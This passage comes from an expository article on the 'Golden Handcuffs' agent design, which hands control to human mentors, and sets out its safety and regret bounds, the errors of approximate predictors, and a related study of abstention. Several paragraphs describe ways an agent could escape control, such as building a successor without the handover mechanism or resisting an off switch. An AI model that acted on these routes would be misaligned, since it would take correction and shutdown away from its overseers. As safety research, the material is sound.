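never causes E until a mentor has done so. Unlike the guarantee for the pessimistic agent, this one has no probability of failure. A single value of L covers every event up to the corresponding complexity, including events that nobody has thought of. If a mentor causes E, a mentor also has control immediately afterwards and can take precautions, including shutting the agent down.

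A larger L also protects against some later occurrences of E. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log₂²(n + 1) is greater than L/2^(K(E) + C). If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the mentors must cause E at least 36 times before the agent can.

### What a large L can cost

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to guard against it. A larger L also gives the agent more reasons to hand over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the predicted value is −1 or less is at most

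L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior mass of the true environment. To bring the value down to −1, the mixture must give future negative rewards a discounted average probability of at least 1/L. Since negative rewards never occur, those probabilities are prediction errors, and the prior mass limits their total. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent has to predict rewards further ahead as γ approaches 1.

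For L = 100, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 13,900 steps. If E takes 20 bits to describe and i is 10, then L must be about 2.1 billion, ignoring the other constants, and the bound rises to about 300 billion steps. The actual period of dependence may be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Scheduled exploration adds to this. For γ = 0.9, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound allows mentors to spend up to 35 percent of the first million steps exploring, and up to 5 percent of the first billion. The share eventually goes to zero.

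In return, the agent's *regret* against its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. This regret measures how far the agent's value at each step falls short of what the mentor could achieve from the same position. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps is at most of order T^(2/3) log T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. The constants grow roughly with L². With one mentor and the values from the first example (L = 100, γ = 0.9 and w = 2⁻²⁰), the bound becomes informative only after about 260 quadrillion steps. Like the earlier bounds that start from the agent's current position, it also leaves out damage that the agent can no longer undo.

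### Good surprises, unsafe mentors and successors

The Golden Handcuffs agent uses the universal mixture, so no program can compute it. No program can even decide in every case whether the handover rule applies. Guarding only against events that a program can check quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, would make the agent computable but still very slow.

The proof also applies to good events. The agent can't be the first to achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, provided the outcome is simple enough for L to cover. Lowering L would allow more of these achievements but also more disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

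The arrangement's safety depends on the mentors never causing the bad event. This is a demanding assumption, because a mentor may have to take over in a situation that the agent or another mentor created. A policy that is safe when followed from the start may not prevent the bad event from a state that it would never have reached itself.

The length of an event's description matters too. "The agent has just moved to state 6" is short, but "the agent has just done something its designers would regret" may take as many bits to describe as human values do. A related problem is that some disasters happen long after the action that causes them. In the post about the pessimistic agent, Cohen notes that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause E later" is itself an event that happens as soon as the agent acts. But recognising that event may take much more computation than recognising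 E.

The agent might also build a successor without the handover mechanism, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor. The agent plans as though it will never hand over control. A similar proposal aims to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by having it plan as though the switch did nothing. Such an agent may still learn that people expect the switch to work and try to stop them from exploiting this. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the handover.

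An agent without a trustworthy mentor may still be able to abstain from acting. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that receives an input at each step and either acts or abstains. It abstains when an input looks unfamiliar, because some mistakes are irreparable. An agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. If every input is far from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to discover where acting is worthwhile, and its regret can't grow more slowly than time.

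Plaut's algorithm achieves slower growth when the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is mainly useful for low-dimensional inputs. This form of caution depends on a measure of distance between inputs, while the Golden Handcuffs agent relies on the length of descriptions.

### Handing over with an approximate predictor

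A practical version of the Golden Handcuffs agent would have to estimate its value with an approximate predictor, and so might hand over at the wrong times. Suwandi calculates how large a margin for error it needs, in a simplified setting with episodes of fixed length. Returns range from −L to 1. Suppose the predictor misjudges the value of any policy by at most a fraction b of that range, and imperfect planning lowers the agent's estimate by at most ζ. The approximate agent then makes the same handover decision as the exact one whenever the true predicted value, the one under the exact mixture, is more than

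(L + 1)b + ζ

away from the threshold.

In an earlier section, a training error of 0.001 bits led to a value error of up to 0.047. The margin is about 4.7 if this limit, b, holds for every policy, L is 100, and planning is perfect. In the one-step example, the expected reward of −1.8 is only 0.8 below the threshold, which is less than the margin, so an approximate agent with no alternative to state 6 might fail to hand over. To rule that out, b would have to be below about 0.008.

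The agent can instead use a more conservative threshold, −1 + (L + 1)b, so that it never misses a handover the exact agent would make. With b = 0.047 and L = 100, this threshold is about 3.7. No value can exceed 1, so the agent would always hand over.

The agent can act under the conservative rule only if (L + 1)b is less than 2. If L is 2.1 billion, as in the example with a 20-bit event, b has to be below about one billionth. Suwandi's bound guarantees this only if the training error is below about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, even when the agent reaches no situation more often than it occurs in the training data. Suwandi cautions that this doesn't show that a larger L makes a real agent less safe, because L also changes the predicted values and the policies the agent chooses.

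Handovers matter most in unusual situations, where training data are scarcest. If a situation arises in a fraction p of training episodes, the predictor's error from that point on can be 1/p times its average error over a whole episode. For example, suppose one episode in 1,000 begins with a warning light, and the next observation is then always 0. A predictor that gives this observation a probability of one half, and is otherwise perfect, has an average training error of only 0.001 bits per episode. But after the warning light, its estimate of a return that depends on the next observation can be off by one half.

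An approximate agent can be less safe than the exact one even if it always hands over at the right times. In the earlier example of two equally likely environments that reward different actions, both agents predict a positive value, so with a threshold of 0 neither hands over. But they choose different actions, so in one of the environments only the exact agent gets the reward. An approximate version of the guarantee therefore also has to cover the actions an agent takes between handovers, which Suwandi leaves as an open problem.
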